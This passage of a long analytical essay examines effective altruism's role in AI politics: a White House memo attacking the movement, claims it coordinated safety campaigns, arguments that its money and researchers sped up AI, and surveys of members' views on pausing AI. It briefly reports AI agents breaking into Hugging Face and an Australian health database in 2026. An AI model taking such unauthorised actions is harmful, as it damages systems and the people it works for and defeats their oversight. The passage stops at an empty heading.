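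On 17 September, Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*, described officials casting effective altruists as the enemy in posts promoting AI. A memo began to circulate in the White House the following week. Curi and Caputo (2026), who obtained a copy, reported in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* that its author accused the movement of having "built the AI-doom pipeline" and of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families" and possible machine minds over Americans. The author also brought up abortion, veganism and Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, and named Amodei as one of the people who built the movement.

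A political adviser to Trump who does not work for the White House wrote the memo, which was not official policy. Its themes had already appeared in July in Pirate Wires' *Misanthropic Altruism* (2026), which opened with the thought that your daughter's smile is dearer to you than a stranger's and accused effective altruists of treating that preference as an evolutionary defect. Not all the hostility came from Trump's side. A Democratic donor who has invested in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' beliefs are "crazy" and dangerous.

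Forlini attributes the campaign to the administration's fear of losing ground to China and its fear that a slowdown would bring down a stock market that AI companies had been holding up. Attacking an unfamiliar movement was also easier than arguing with the heads of four AI companies, who had asked for much the same thing.

### Which links are on record

Wang's October article in the *Stanford Review* is the fullest attempt to show that effective altruists coordinated these events. Wang alleges a "premeditated effort" that used three events: the July break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models; the "Pacing the Frontier" letter; and Coxon's resignation. Many of the facts are on record, but Wang mostly infers the coordination from them.

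| Subject | On record | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| The letter | Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, gave it organisational support | They, rather than the employees who signed, were behind it |
| Page Hedley of Guidelight | Has had an EA Forum account since 2015, spoke at a movement conference in 2016 and was a director at Longview Philanthropy in 2024–25 | These ties explain Guidelight's part in the letter |
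| Steven Adler of Guidelight | Gave to a political fund whose money comes largely, through another group, from Anthropic | Adler and Anthropic were working together |
| Two bills in Congress | Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte introduced them two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in; Anthropic ranks high among sources of donations to both | The donations helped to produce the bills |

Hedley's history does connect him to the movement, as does his advisory role at the Forecasting Research Institute, which gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving. Other links are much weaker. Wang mentions that Longview received $17.9 million from FTX's charitable fund, but FTX collapsed more than a year before Hedley became a director at Longview. Wang also counts Adler's time at the Roots of Progress Institute as a link, because the article describes its founder, Jason Crawford, as a "fellow effective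 altruist". The article gives no source for that description, and Crawford is best known for writing in praise of technological progress.

"Premeditated" is the hardest word to justify. Nobody in the movement could have arranged for OpenAI's agents to break into Hugging Face. Organisers may well have had a letter ready, or written one quickly, and released it while people were paying attention, as campaigners of every kind do. More than a thousand employees still had to decide to sign it.

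Campaigners could likewise use Coxon's resignation without having arranged it. He told Axios that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain by "juicing up" the company's valuation (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026). This answers the common suspicion that warnings about powerful AI are advertisements for it. It doesn't rule out that friends in the movement encouraged him, but a sincerely frightened person might also give up the shares. ContentGrip's *One resignation, 115 million views, and a Senate briefing* describes how current colleagues at Anthropic publicly agreed with him. They may have been following a plan, or they may have reached the same conclusion from working on the same technology.

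This kind of suspicion can be impossible to disprove. Amy Kremer, a longtime Trump supporter, is the public face of Humans First, a group that wants careful regulation of AI. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) asks whether she could be the "witting or unwitting conservative face" of a movement that effective altruists launched. If unwitting allies count, anyone who agrees with effective altruists about AI can be considered part of their network, even without having met one.

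### Singer's reply

In October Singer responded to the Defense Department and the memo's line about shrimp. He contrasted a movement whose donors give to charities expected to save hundreds of thousands of lives with an administration that had cut aid to the world's poorest people. He also said effective altruists had been right about AI. A decade ago they warned that AI might not do what people wanted, and in 2026 AI agents broke into Hugging Face and an Australian government health database. Singer says he is "not an AI doomer" and believes AI can go well.

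The lives saved are good evidence against the claim that effective altruists don't care about real people. They don't address the complaint about families, because the memo objects to helping foreigners first, which is what sending malaria nets to Malawi does. A better reply to that complaint is that someone who gives away a tenth of their income still has nine-tenths for their family and everything else. The hacks show that AI agents can do harmful things nobody asked for, as the movement predicted, but they fall far short of showing that AI will kill everyone.

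Singer also concedes that effective altruists inspired leaders at the AI companies to call for a slower pace. If so, Sacks is right that the movement's ideas have reached powerful people, and the disagreement is about whether those ideas are true.

The source of the funding doesn't determine whether the warnings about AI are correct. Adelstein told Roytburg that even AI developers see a chance of a few percent that AI causes extinction, and that some wealthy people agreeing with them "isn't an argument against it". The funding does affect how strongly the organisations' agreement counts as evidence. If fifty organisations depend on one foundation, which chose them partly because they shared its concerns, their warnings count for much less than fifty separate judgements. The views of people outside the network and the behaviour of the AI systems themselves deserve more weight. Similarly, Sacks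 made his career investing in technology companies, which is a reason to check his claims about China but doesn't make them wrong.

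## The charge that effective altruism sped AI up

Sacks accuses effective altruists of holding AI back, while other critics accuse them of helping to build it. These other critics disagree about what makes AI dangerous. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who lost her job at Google after co-writing a paper on the risks of large language models, thinks warnings about human extinction distract people from the harm AI is already doing. Remmelt Ellen, who has supported research teams at a training programme called AI Safety Camp, believes the warnings and blames safety researchers for bringing the danger closer.

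Both charges concern acceleration as a side effect, so they could be true even if nobody wanted AI sooner. Whether they are true depends on what would have happened without the movement's money and people.

### Gebru and Torres on the race for general AI

Torres, a philosopher who was a longtermist for many years, and Gebru trace the AI race to a group of overlapping beliefs they call TESCREAL, short for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. In a 2023 conversation with Gebru, transcribed in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres calls transhumanism the backbone of the group. Transhumanists want to use technology to go beyond the limits of the human body and mind. Longtermism adds a concern for the people who may live in the future. Torres cites an estimate of 10⁵⁸ such people,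 compared with 1.3 billion people now in poverty.

Some people with these beliefs expect AI to bring paradise, and others expect it to kill everyone. Gebru considers these views "two sides of the same coin", because both groups conclude that people like themselves must take charge of AI. She describes a cycle in which people worried about AI start a company to build it safely, a technology giant gains control, and the next worried group starts another. Google bought DeepMind, so Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI. OpenAI then grew close to Microsoft, and some of its staff left to found Anthropic. Ellen describes the same sequence.

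*The TESCREAL Bundle*, a web page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, summarises the paper she wrote with Torres. They argue that the goal of general AI has its roots in twentieth-century eugenics, and that the people building it use the language of safety "to evade accountability" for harming marginalised groups.

In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, Brennan questions whether the label is informative. The question is reasonable, since the label covers both people who want to race ahead with AI and people who are terrified of it. It can describe a social circle, but it can't explain why one member funded an AI company and another refused to. It also makes effective altruism look responsible for things that other people did. Gebru names Musk and Peter Thiel as funders of DeepMind, but both are billionaires with many interests. Gebru also heard from an attendee that Thiel spoke at an effective altruism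 conference, but speaking there is thin evidence that he belonged to the movement.

### The people AI already harms

Gebru thinks believing in a vast future makes almost any present harm look small. She recalls that when CNN asked Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, about her warnings, he called them minuscule compared with his own. Meanwhile, she says, AI companies were taking artists' work without permission and paying Kenyan workers to filter ChatGPT's output. One worker said five months of the work had affected his mind so badly that he lost his family. Gebru wants governments to deal with the exploitation of workers, stolen data, floods of machine-written text and wrongful criminal accusations caused by face recognition.

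AlgorithmWatch makes a milder complaint. It takes long-term risks seriously, but thinks superintelligence gets too much attention while existing models already need urgent regulation.

Hinton's remark shows a famous scientist brushing present harms aside, but it doesn't show that governments or funders did less about those harms as a result. To test that, one would have to check whether legislators, newspapers and grantmakers paid less attention to bias or working conditions after extinction became front-page news in 2023. They may have paid more, since someone who starts worrying about AI for one reason can easily find another. Gebru's evidence about her own field is more direct. She says that she could once avoid people who talked about saving humanity from AI, but that by 2023 they were at the forefront of its funding and she felt they were preventing her from doing her job.

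Her complaint could be right even if effective altruists did not speed AI up at all. It is also compatible with Sacks's complaint that they made people too afraid of AI, because fear of extinction could both crowd out other concerns and make the public more hostile to the technology.

### Ellen on the researchers who feared AI

Ellen examines eight people who worked together at OpenAI and went on to found, lead or advise Anthropic. He argues that they sped up the arrival of advanced AI by enlarging OpenAI's language models so quickly and then founding a competitor, and that their safety work could not make up for this. He calls them moderate accelerationists. One reader found the term misleading because most people at Anthropic don't want AI sooner for its own sake. That objection is fair about their motives but doesn't answer Ellen's charge about their actions.

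The researchers built larger models partly because they expected other companies to do so soon anyway. Amodei also argued that OpenAI should build the models first and hold them back while it made them safe. Others wanted to avoid the overhang of stored-up computing power that critics of a pause fear. Paul Christiano, one of the eight, later guessed that avoiding the overhang had done more good than all the extra safety work that slower progress would have allowed.

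Ellen rejects all of this. He doubts that anyone else was about to build such large models. He points out that OpenAI published its methods and began selling access to GPT-3 in June 2020, so the plan to hold back failed. He also says that when a company uses more chips, manufacturers make more, which gives later developers more computing power to scale up with.

He and Gebru agree that a manufacturer of cars or medical devices states what a product is for and tests it for that use, while the makers of general AI don't say what it is for. Jaiswal's *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025) reports the same objection to "undefined" applications in its summary of Gebru and Torres's paper. People can accept this argument whether they worry about biased hiring software or human extinction.

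In *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, Samin is blunter about Anthropic. He says its part in the race "makes everyone fall dead sooner and with a higher probability". He tells people not to help make its models more capable, but does not rule out safety work there. An Anthropic employee who joined in 2021 replied to Ellen that many of Samin's factual claims were wrong, and said they would have quit years ago if they agreed with him. Another reader thought the small delay from staying out of the race would not be worth leaving the work to people who worry less.

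Ellen also accuses Anthropic of weakening the law. In 2024 the company opposed the original version of SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have let the state sue AI developers over inadequate safety plans before any harm occurred. Anthropic preferred to hold companies liable after a catastrophe. It weakly supported the amended bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. Newsom was unlikely to sign a stricter bill, so the lobbying probably did little to speed AI up, although firm support from the start might have made a veto harder.

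He also makes his own version of the complaint about distraction, arguing that Anthropic warns about dangers it can address at little expense, such as biological weapons, but keeps quiet when a warning might lose it customers, as with military use of AI. Anthropic's refusal of military terms in early 2026 has weakened that argument.

### The money on record

Four transactions account for most of the argument about money.

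| Date | Investor or donor | Company | Amount | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2014 | Jaan Tallinn, through an investment fund | DeepMind | About 1% of the shares | To invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety |
| March 2017 | Open Philanthropy | OpenAI | $30 million over three years, for no shares | To help shape OpenAI's approach to safety and governance |
| May 2021 | Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz and others | Anthropic | $124 million | Research on AI systems that people can steer, understand and rely on |
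| 2022 | Sam Bankman-Fried, Tallinn and others | Anthropic | $580 million, about $500 million of it from FTX | Large-scale experiments on the safety of AI models |

The purpose given for Tallinn's investment in DeepMind comes from his later description of his general policy, so it may not be exactly what he had in mind at the time.

### DeepMind

Tallinn, who co-founded Skype, talked about AI with Eliezer Yudkowsky for four hours in March 2009. Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* describes how he later invested in DeepMind and joined its board. According to the headline, he thinks he failed.

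His money probably made little difference. He did not invest in DeepMind's first funding round, though his fund joined the next two. When Google bought the company in 2014 for about $600 million, his 1% stake would have been worth about $6 million. By contrast, Pulse's *Peter Thiel's fund owned more shares than DeepMind's cofounders* puts the Thiel fund's share at 27%, based on the British company register. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive, held 21%.

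Ellen says that Yudkowsky introduced Thiel to DeepMind, which may have mattered more. If Hassabis could not otherwise have reached Thiel or a similar investor, one of the people most afraid of AI helped launch one of the main companies building it. But Hassabis may well have found another way, and Yudkowsky belonged to the circle around LessWrong before effective altruism had a name.

### The OpenAI grant

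Open Philanthropy explained its grant in unusual detail in *OpenAI — General Support* (2017), which says that the case for the money "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership". Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's head, would join OpenAI's board and oversee safety and governance with another member. He planned to visit about once a week and to push for research on alignment and AI policy. Open Philanthropy thought that if very powerful AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than groups that worked only on reducing risks.

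OpenAI had asked about funding for safety research, but Open Philanthropy offered general support instead. OpenAI could therefore spend the money on making its models more capable, which was most of its work. Open Philanthropy knew this, and sought a company at the forefront of AI because it expected such companies to matter most. In its published reasons, Open Philanthropy did not consider whether the money might bring dangerous AI sooner, a surprising omission for a grant meant to reduce the danger.

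Open Philanthropy did disclose some personal ties to OpenAI. Amodei and Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela, now the president of Anthropic.

It is hard to say how much OpenAI needed the money. Open Philanthropy said OpenAI had significant other income, but did not publish what share of OpenAI's funding it provided. The $30 million was small compared with the $1 billion Microsoft agreed to invest two years later, but OpenAI was a much smaller organisation in 2017, and $10 million a year could have paid for a good deal of its research. Another donor might have replaced the money, perhaps without asking for a board seat.

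On the Effective Altruism Forum, one user worried that if the grant had contributed even 0.001% to speeding up the race, it could have done more harm than good. Another replied that this would be an excellent trade if the grant made OpenAI 5% more focused on alignment, although they thought the real speed-up was much larger. A 0.001% speed-up would bring a technology that is ten years away forward by less than an hour. The first user made a stronger point in complaining that the grant's defenders had left acceleration out of their accounts.

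A third possibility is that the grant mattered mainly as an endorsement. The second user thought it might have encouraged people who cared about AI risk to work at OpenAI, though it was not the reason most of them did. The user guessed that such people had sped AI up by six months to three years, and that the money had added very little. The user still thought the grant was probably one of Open Philanthropy's best, because it had led OpenAI to take alignment more seriously.

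Karnofsky later said that faster AI is bad, all else equal, because it leaves less time to prepare. He did not accept that OpenAI had been bad for the world, but called the question "highly debatable". An ordinary donor would have been less likely to ask for the board seat than for any other part of the grant, but how much influence the seat brought is also uncertain. In November 2023, after Karnofsky had left the board, it dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, but he returned within days.

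### Would Anthropic have found other investors?

Gebru's claim that most of Anthropic's money came from Bankman-Fried is correct for the company's early years. Its first two funding rounds raised $704 million, and FTX's roughly $500 million would be about 71% of that. Anthropic (2021) announced that Tallinn had led the first round, joined by investors including Moskovitz, former Google head Eric Schmidt, and a non-profit called the Center for Emerging Risk Research. According to Anthropic, Bankman-Fried led the second, joined by his colleagues Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh. Neither announcement gives the amount each investor paid.

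Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reports that Anthropic has now raised $141 billion. The first two rounds make up half of one percent of that, but this share is a poor guide to how much they mattered, because almost all the rest came after ChatGPT had persuaded investors that language models could be very profitable.

Tallinn replied to Ellen in person. He said well-known AI founders have no trouble raising money, and that in most alternative histories venture capitalists would have funded Anthropic from the start, as they did several other companies founded by people from OpenAI. He thought Anthropic could have raised as much without him and Moskovitz, perhaps on better terms. He also defended his policy of investing in AI and spending the proceeds on safety, arguing that his investments do best when AI advances quickly, which is also when the world most needs his donations.

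For the first round, he is probably right. Schmidt's investment shows that money was available from outside the movement, and some of the founders had just built GPT-3. The second round would have been harder to replace. Anthropic had around 40 employees and no product on sale, and ChatGPT was still months away. It isn't obvious that anyone else would have invested $580 million. Without FTX, Anthropic might have stayed much smaller until the boom of 2023.

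Even so, AI might have advanced at least as fast if Anthropic had been smaller. OpenAI was ahead of it in 2022, and Anthropic held back the first version of Claude that year to use it for safety research. Tallinn believes the founders chose sympathetic investors because they didn't want profit to shape their early strategy. Venture capitalists might have pressed them to release Claude at once, so the movement's money could have slowed the race a little in 2022. After that, Anthropic competed openly. In July 2023 it became the first company to offer a model that could read about 75,000 words at a time, roughly three times as much as ChatGPT could.

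Tallinn did concede that, under functional decision theory, it is fair to criticise people who invest in a technology they fear. On this theory, you should choose as though you were also choosing for everyone who reasons as you do. You then can't excuse an investment by saying that somebody else would have made it, at least if those other people share your reasoning, because if you refused, they would too.

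This concession is limited, because a venture capitalist who thinks AI will be safe and profitable doesn't reason like Tallinn and would still invest if Tallinn refused. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic, doubts that the theory applies to human beings in practice. He refused for the simpler reasons that he didn't want to seem to approve of the company's plans or become biased in its favour.

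Tallinn agreed that the approval implied by his investment was a serious concern and said it had made him hesitate. He thought it plausible, though unclear, that naming sympathetic investors had helped Anthropic recruit its first staff. A venture capitalist could have provided the money, but would have struggled to provide that help, because a young researcher worried about extinction would have cared more about Tallinn's judgement than a venture capitalist's. It would also have been hard for a venture capitalist to provide the wider support Anthropic received from people in AI safety, some of whom advised engineers to work there.

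### The people behind GPT

The best evidence for the charge concerns research rather than money. Anthropic lists GPT-3, scaling laws and learning from human preferences among its team's earlier work.

Christiano, Amodei and colleagues published a method for training AI from human preferences in 2017. A person watches two short clips of an AI's behaviour and picks the better one. A second program learns from many such choices to predict which behaviour people will prefer, and the AI then trains to get high scores from that program. The method worked on Atari games and simulated robots, including one that learned to do a backflip, and people had to judge less than 1% of what the AI did.

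Amodei wanted to try this on a system that could discuss human values, which required a better language model. He worked with Alec Radford, who had built the first GPT, and their teams trained GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). In her book about OpenAI, the journalist Karen Hao writes that Amodei wanted to use all 10,000 chips in a new Microsoft supercomputer for the next model. Many colleagues doubted it would work, and some preferred to scale up gradually, but Amodei insisted and other leaders backed him. That model, GPT-3, had 175 billion parameters.

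Amodei's friend Jared Kaplan had meanwhile led a study of scaling laws, which describe how a model improves as its developers add data, computing power and parameters. The team published the results in January 2020. Anyone with enough money to train a larger model could now estimate how much better it would perform.

Hao's reporting suggests that rivals were not close to doing the same. Jeff Dean, then head of research at Google, saw GPT-3 and urged colleagues to pool their computing power for a single giant model, but the company's leaders refused until ChatGPT alarmed them. Researchers at Meta also asked for more resources and didn't get them. A Chinese researcher told Hao that no team in China could have raised $1 billion for such an uncertain project. DeepMind moved sooner, but partly because Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, brought over a memo in favour of scaling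 up language models.

This makes it hard to believe that GPT-3 would have appeared when it did without them. The Anthropic employee who answered Ellen does not consider Hao a reliable source on the company, so the details warrant some caution. But the researchers' own papers also describe the main events.

The extent of the movement's responsibility is less clear. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, officially directed the work on scaling and was eager to test his own theory about it. Radford also wanted larger models, and Altman wanted the attempt to be as ambitious as possible. None of them needed effective altruism as a reason to pursue scale. Amodei and Christiano had much closer ties to the movement through Open Philanthropy, but Ellen counts several of their collaborators as safety researchers without showing that all of them were effective altruists.

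By a rough estimate, Amodei himself may have brought GPT-3 forward by about a year. GPT-3 was about 117 times as large as GPT-2, or slightly more than two tenfold increases, and the estimate assumes that his more cautious colleagues would have made those increases one at a time, a year apart. They might have moved faster, or another company might have overtaken them.

Ellen's argument about learning from human preferences is weaker. He says the method made language models polite enough to sell, and so helped to start the boom. But when he discusses its benefits, he says any company in the lead would have trained its models to be polite anyway, because customers and regulators would have demanded it. If so, someone else would soon have made the models polite enough to sell, and he should discount the method's harms for the same reason he discounts its benefits.

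### How many months?

The documents show who gave the money and who wrote the papers. Hao's account of Amodei pushing for a bigger jump is less certain than those facts, but well supported. Every estimate of how much sooner AI will arrive is a guess. Ellen thinks OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years, but OpenAI existed before Open Philanthropy funded it, so the movement isn't responsible for all of that speedup.

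For a grant, the estimate has three parts:

months of speed-up = (months of work the money pays for) × (share nobody else would have paid for) × (months sooner AI arrives per extra month of that work)

Suppose OpenAI spent $2.5 million a month in 2017, so that $30 million paid for a year of work. All the numbers in the table are invented.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months of work | 12 | 12 | 12 |
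| Share nobody else would have paid for | 10% | 50% | 100% |
| Months sooner per extra month of work | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Speed-up | 4 days | 1.5 months | 6 months |

Better evidence could narrow this range. OpenAI's nonprofit tax filings should show what it spent. Letters from other donors might show who would have replaced the grant and how quickly. The last factor is the hardest to estimate, because it requires finding out what OpenAI postponed when money was short and whether that work later led to better models.

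A useful way to judge whether research sped AI up is to compare the date a team published it with the date somebody else would have discovered it. Historians could estimate the second date from records that Google, DeepMind and Meta made before they saw GPT-3. Ellen's case would be much weaker if Google's files from 2019 contained a half-finished plan for a giant language model, and stronger if nobody there was considering one until 2021.

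Knowing exactly when ChatGPT would have appeared without these researchers would not establish when superintelligence would arrive. If the boom had begun two years later, and the effective computing power that a given sum buys had doubled each year, companies would have started with four times as much for the same money and might have made up some of the lost time. But investment in AI also pays for better chips, so a later boom could have slowed chip progress and left companies with less than four times as much. The two-year delay might therefore have shrunk to a few months by the time AI became dangerous, or it might have lasted in full.

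## Whether the movement has a position on AI at all

Sacks and Ellen accuse effective altruists of opposite things, but both assume that the movement can act as a body. Unlike a political party or a company, effective altruism has no conference vote or board to set its policy. Anyone who says that it favours or opposes a pause has to infer this from what its organisations say, what its members believe, where its money goes, or what its best-known people do, and each may well suggest a different answer.

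### A question instead of a policy

Many effective altruists would say that the movement can't have a position on AI, because it is a way of asking how to do the most good rather than an answer to that question. Neither of the two beliefs that the Centre for Effective Altruism considers essential mentions AI. People who accept both could still disagree about whether to pause AI development, because some expect AI to kill people and others expect people to die because of the delay. That is a disagreement about facts, which their shared values can't settle.

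Several people made versions of this argument to AFP in November 2026, eNCA reports. Zachary Robinson accepted that AI safety now gets more emphasis than any other cause, but said "it would be false to say EA is AI safety". Shanil Wijesinghe, who works for a Canadian non-profit and was at a movement conference in New York, called effective altruism a "values-based movement" whose values people can interpret differently. Sjir Hoeijmakers acknowledged that without a leader "sometimes the story doesn't get told", but said the movement was now large enough to be "really influencing the world".

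Jamie E and Moss (2024), reporting in *EA Survey* on surveys from 2022 and 2023, found that respondents leaned strongly towards saying that the movement's abstract principles mattered more to them than its specific causes. Another question asked whether they would have got involved if the community had not been seriously engaged with the causes they cared about most at the time. About 57% thought they probably would have, but the causes were important enough to almost a third of respondents that they thought they probably would not have joined without them.

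The usual reply is that a movement has institutions as well as a definition, and can be judged by what those institutions fund and recommend. William Thibeau of the Claremont Institute, a conservative think tank, takes this view in Compact. He argues that effective altruists present their conclusions as neutral arithmetic, but that a unit such as lives saved per dollar already reflects a view about what matters. By his count, six grantmakers aligned with the movement spent $1.25 billion in 2025. He wants Congress to demand disclosure of the grantmaking networks that fund AI companies important to national security.

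Thibeau is hostile, but he has a point about the institutions. A newcomer who asks effective altruists how to do the most good will hear a lot about AI, and 80,000 Hours now concentrates on it. Effective altruists can prioritize AI without agreeing on a policy, though. Elmore, Carlsmith and Karnofsky all think AI is among the most important problems in the world, but they disagree about whether anyone should work at Anthropic.

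Coefficient Giving, the movement's largest funder, also hasn't adopted a policy on AI. It says it has no "single theory of change for how to make AI go well", and that it spreads its grants over work that looks useful in many possible futures. Its choices still favour some policies over others. It turned down Elmore's pause campaign, for example. But its grants don't commit other effective altruists to the same view, and many of them think it chose wrongly.

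### How members rank AI

The best evidence about members' priorities comes from the EA Survey, which the think tank Rethink Priorities runs. In the 2024 round, about 1,850 people rated how much of the movement's resources each cause should receive, on a five-step scale from none to "top priority". Pedersen and Moss, in *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, report that AI risks tied for first place with global health and poverty. About 70% of respondents rated each a top or near-top priority, though slightly more gave AI the "top priority" rating (35% against 30%). That is a large change from 2015, when global health led easily.

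The survey also asked people to divide the movement's resources between broad groups of causes. On average they gave about 37% to helping people in the near term, 35% to longtermist causes, which included global catastrophic risks, and 24% to animals. Self-described highly engaged members gave 39% to longtermist causes and 30% to near-term human ones, while less engaged members gave 30% to longtermist causes and 46% to near-term human ones. So the people most likely to run groups and conferences give AI higher priority than the wider membership does. The view attributed to the movement therefore depends on whether one looks to its organisers or counts everyone equally.

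AI ranked lower in a smaller survey in 2024. AE Studio, which does alignment research, recruited about 250 effective altruists through posts on the EA Forum and LessWrong and asked how promising they found each cause. According to AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, they rated AI risk below global health and animal welfare. They also overestimated how promising other members found it, predicting an average rating of 4.43 out of 5 when the actual average was 3.84.

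A member of the EA Survey team disputed this in the Forum discussion of *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*. The EA Survey's larger samples put AI roughly level with global health, and the more than 500 respondents who worked for effective altruist organisations ranked AI and biosecurity highest. Part of the gap may come from the wording, since respondents can call every cause promising but can't sensibly make them all the top priority. AE Studio also surveyed technical alignment researchers separately, which removed many of the people keenest to prioritise AI from its sample of effective altruists. AE Studio replied that its respondents were active, spending more than five hours a week on a cause, and that the disagreement among them was real.

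The two sides nearly agreed on how the movement is divided. The EA Survey researcher thought one group strongly supports longtermist causes and another doesn't, rather than the whole movement being lukewarm about them. The 2024 survey fits this description. Respondents were neutral on average about whether the very long-term future is the most important consideration in doing good, but their answers clustered on either side of the middle.

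None of these ratings measures how fast members want AI to arrive, since a campaigner for a permanent ban and an engineer at Anthropic could both choose "top priority".

### Polls on slowing it down

Pedersen and Moss do not report asking about slowing or pausing AI. AE Studio did ask, in a survey of about 125 alignment researchers, and roughly two-thirds supported "pausing or dramatically slowing AI development". Many alignment researchers are not effective altruists, so this is better evidence of opinion in the field than in the movement. The same researchers generally rejected the idea that nobody should do alignment research that might make AI more capable, so many who wanted a slowdown evidently still accepted some acceleration as a side effect of their own work.

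The most direct evidence of what effective altruists themselves think is a pair of small polls on the EA Forum in August 2025. David Denkenberger set them up because people at each extreme kept saying that effective altruists were at the other. *Polls on De/Accelerating AI* (Denkenberger, 2025) described 21 positions, from subsidising superintelligence everywhere with no regulation to never building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. Voters placed themselves along this range. The table gives his summary of the 39 votes, with head counts calculated from his percentages.

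| Position | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| Never build AGI | 13% | 5 |
| Pause now in some form | 26% | 10 |
| Pause if a particular event or threshold occurs | 21% | 8 |
| Some other regulation | 31% | 12 |
| Neutral | 5% | 2 |
| Accelerate AI at a safer American company | 5% | 2 |

Denkenberger concluded that there was more evidence that effective altruists wanted to pause or stop AI than to accelerate it. Barnett, who voted for neither regulation nor subsidy, saw in the early results that nobody had taken a more favourable view of acceleration than his. He added that he supported leaving AI alone only for now and would want companies to face legal liability once AI agents improved.

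The poll is weak evidence of what effective altruists think. Fifteen of the 39 voters, or 38%, wanted AI paused now or never built. Even if the voters had been a random sample of effective altruists, the true share could plausibly lie anywhere between 23% and 54%, and in fact they chose to answer a poll about AI on a forum that many members never visit. If people who wanted AI stopped or paused were three times as likely to vote as everyone else, their real share would be about 17%, and if they were only a third as likely, it would be about 65%. Denkenberger himself cautioned that the voters were a tiny subset of effective altruists.

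The scale was also awkward because it put conditional and unconditional policies on one line. It placed making AI progress very slow closer to the "stop" end than pausing after a major disaster, but further from it than pausing in response to mass unemployment. One voter chose moderate regulation, then noticed several conditional pauses further along that he would also support. A reader had told Elmore that only 5% of Forum users wanted to accelerate AI, which would be two people if the figure came from this poll.

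The second poll, on what individuals may do, got 27 votes. Between 67% and 74% thought it acceptable to work at an AI company in some role, depending on how one reads votes that fell between two options. About half of this group accepted jobs that make AI more capable, while the rest accepted only safety work. About a quarter objected to investing in AI companies, and two people seem to have objected to using AI at all.

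On these figures, Miller's proposal to ostracise everyone who works on advanced AI has little support, even among people who mostly want regulation or a pause. The two results conflict less than they appear to, because voters in the first poll were choosing the best policy, while those in the second were judging only what was "ok". Carlsmith, for example, wants a global system to prevent superintelligence but took a job at Anthropic.

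### Where the money goes

Moore (2026), in *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026*, provides figures for checking, at least for 2025, Robinson's claim that global health has received much more money than AI for many years. Moore, who works at Giving What We Can, collected them from organisations that direct money to charities recommended for their cost-effectiveness. The 2025 total was about $2 billion, up from $1.2 billion in 2024. He divided it roughly by cause with help from Anthropic's model Claude. The table converts his percentages into dollars.

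| Funder | Total | Global health | Catastrophic risks, including AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $1 billion | $350 million | $500 million |
| GiveWell | $490 million | $490 million | None |
| All others | $490 million | $200 million | $100 million |
| Together | About $2 billion | About $1 billion | About $600 million |

Robinson was right about 2025. Global health received about 1.7 times as much as all catastrophic risks combined, and its lead over AI alone was larger, because those risks also include pandemics and nuclear war. But the result depends on GiveWell, which funds only global health. At Coefficient Giving, catastrophic risks received more than global health. Coefficient Giving's own *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026) fits Moore's estimate, putting the funder's grants for people and farm animals at over $400 million,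 less than half of what it gave that year.

The lead may also be shrinking. Moore's percentages imply that money for catastrophic risks rose from about $240 million in 2024 to $600 million in 2025. But GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) reports over $400 million in grants by the middle of 2026, nearly as much as in all of 2025, and projects that the year's total will approach or exceed $1 billion.

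Robinson's "many years" is harder to check, as one attempt to compile the funding figures showed. The first version of *Historical EA funding data* (2025) found that the movement's grants had fallen steadily since 2022 and that AI was displacing global health. Readers pointed out that the public database might be missing half of Open Philanthropy's 2025 spending on catastrophic risks, and that GiveWell expected to give far more than the compiler had assumed. The compiler added the missing money and withdrew some of the conclusions.

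The figures for earlier years are firmer and support Robinson. Between 2022 and 2024, grants for global health fell by 9% and longtermist grants by 13%, yet global health lost more dollars, so it must have received at least 1.4 times as much money in 2022.

Another reader pointed out that many foundations with no connection to effective altruism support charities that effective altruists admire, and may provide most of those charities' money. Better records won't settle which funders belong to the movement. Thibeau's six grantmakers spent $1.25 billion in 2025 and those on Moore's much longer list spent $2 billion. The totals differ because Thibeau and Moore each had to decide whom to include.

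Funding totals are also a crude measure of how much people care about a cause. A malaria charity can usually spend another $100 million on nets, but AI safety was short of qualified researchers for years, so a funder that thought AI more important might still have given it less. Broad totals also don't show which AI policies the money supports. Comparing particular grants is more useful for that. Coefficient Giving's grants for technical safety research in 2025 were about 350 times as large as PauseAI US's yearly budget. The largest funder's grants suggest that the movement wants to make AI safe while others build it, but more than a third of Denkenberger's voters wanted to pause or stop development.

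### Whose actions count

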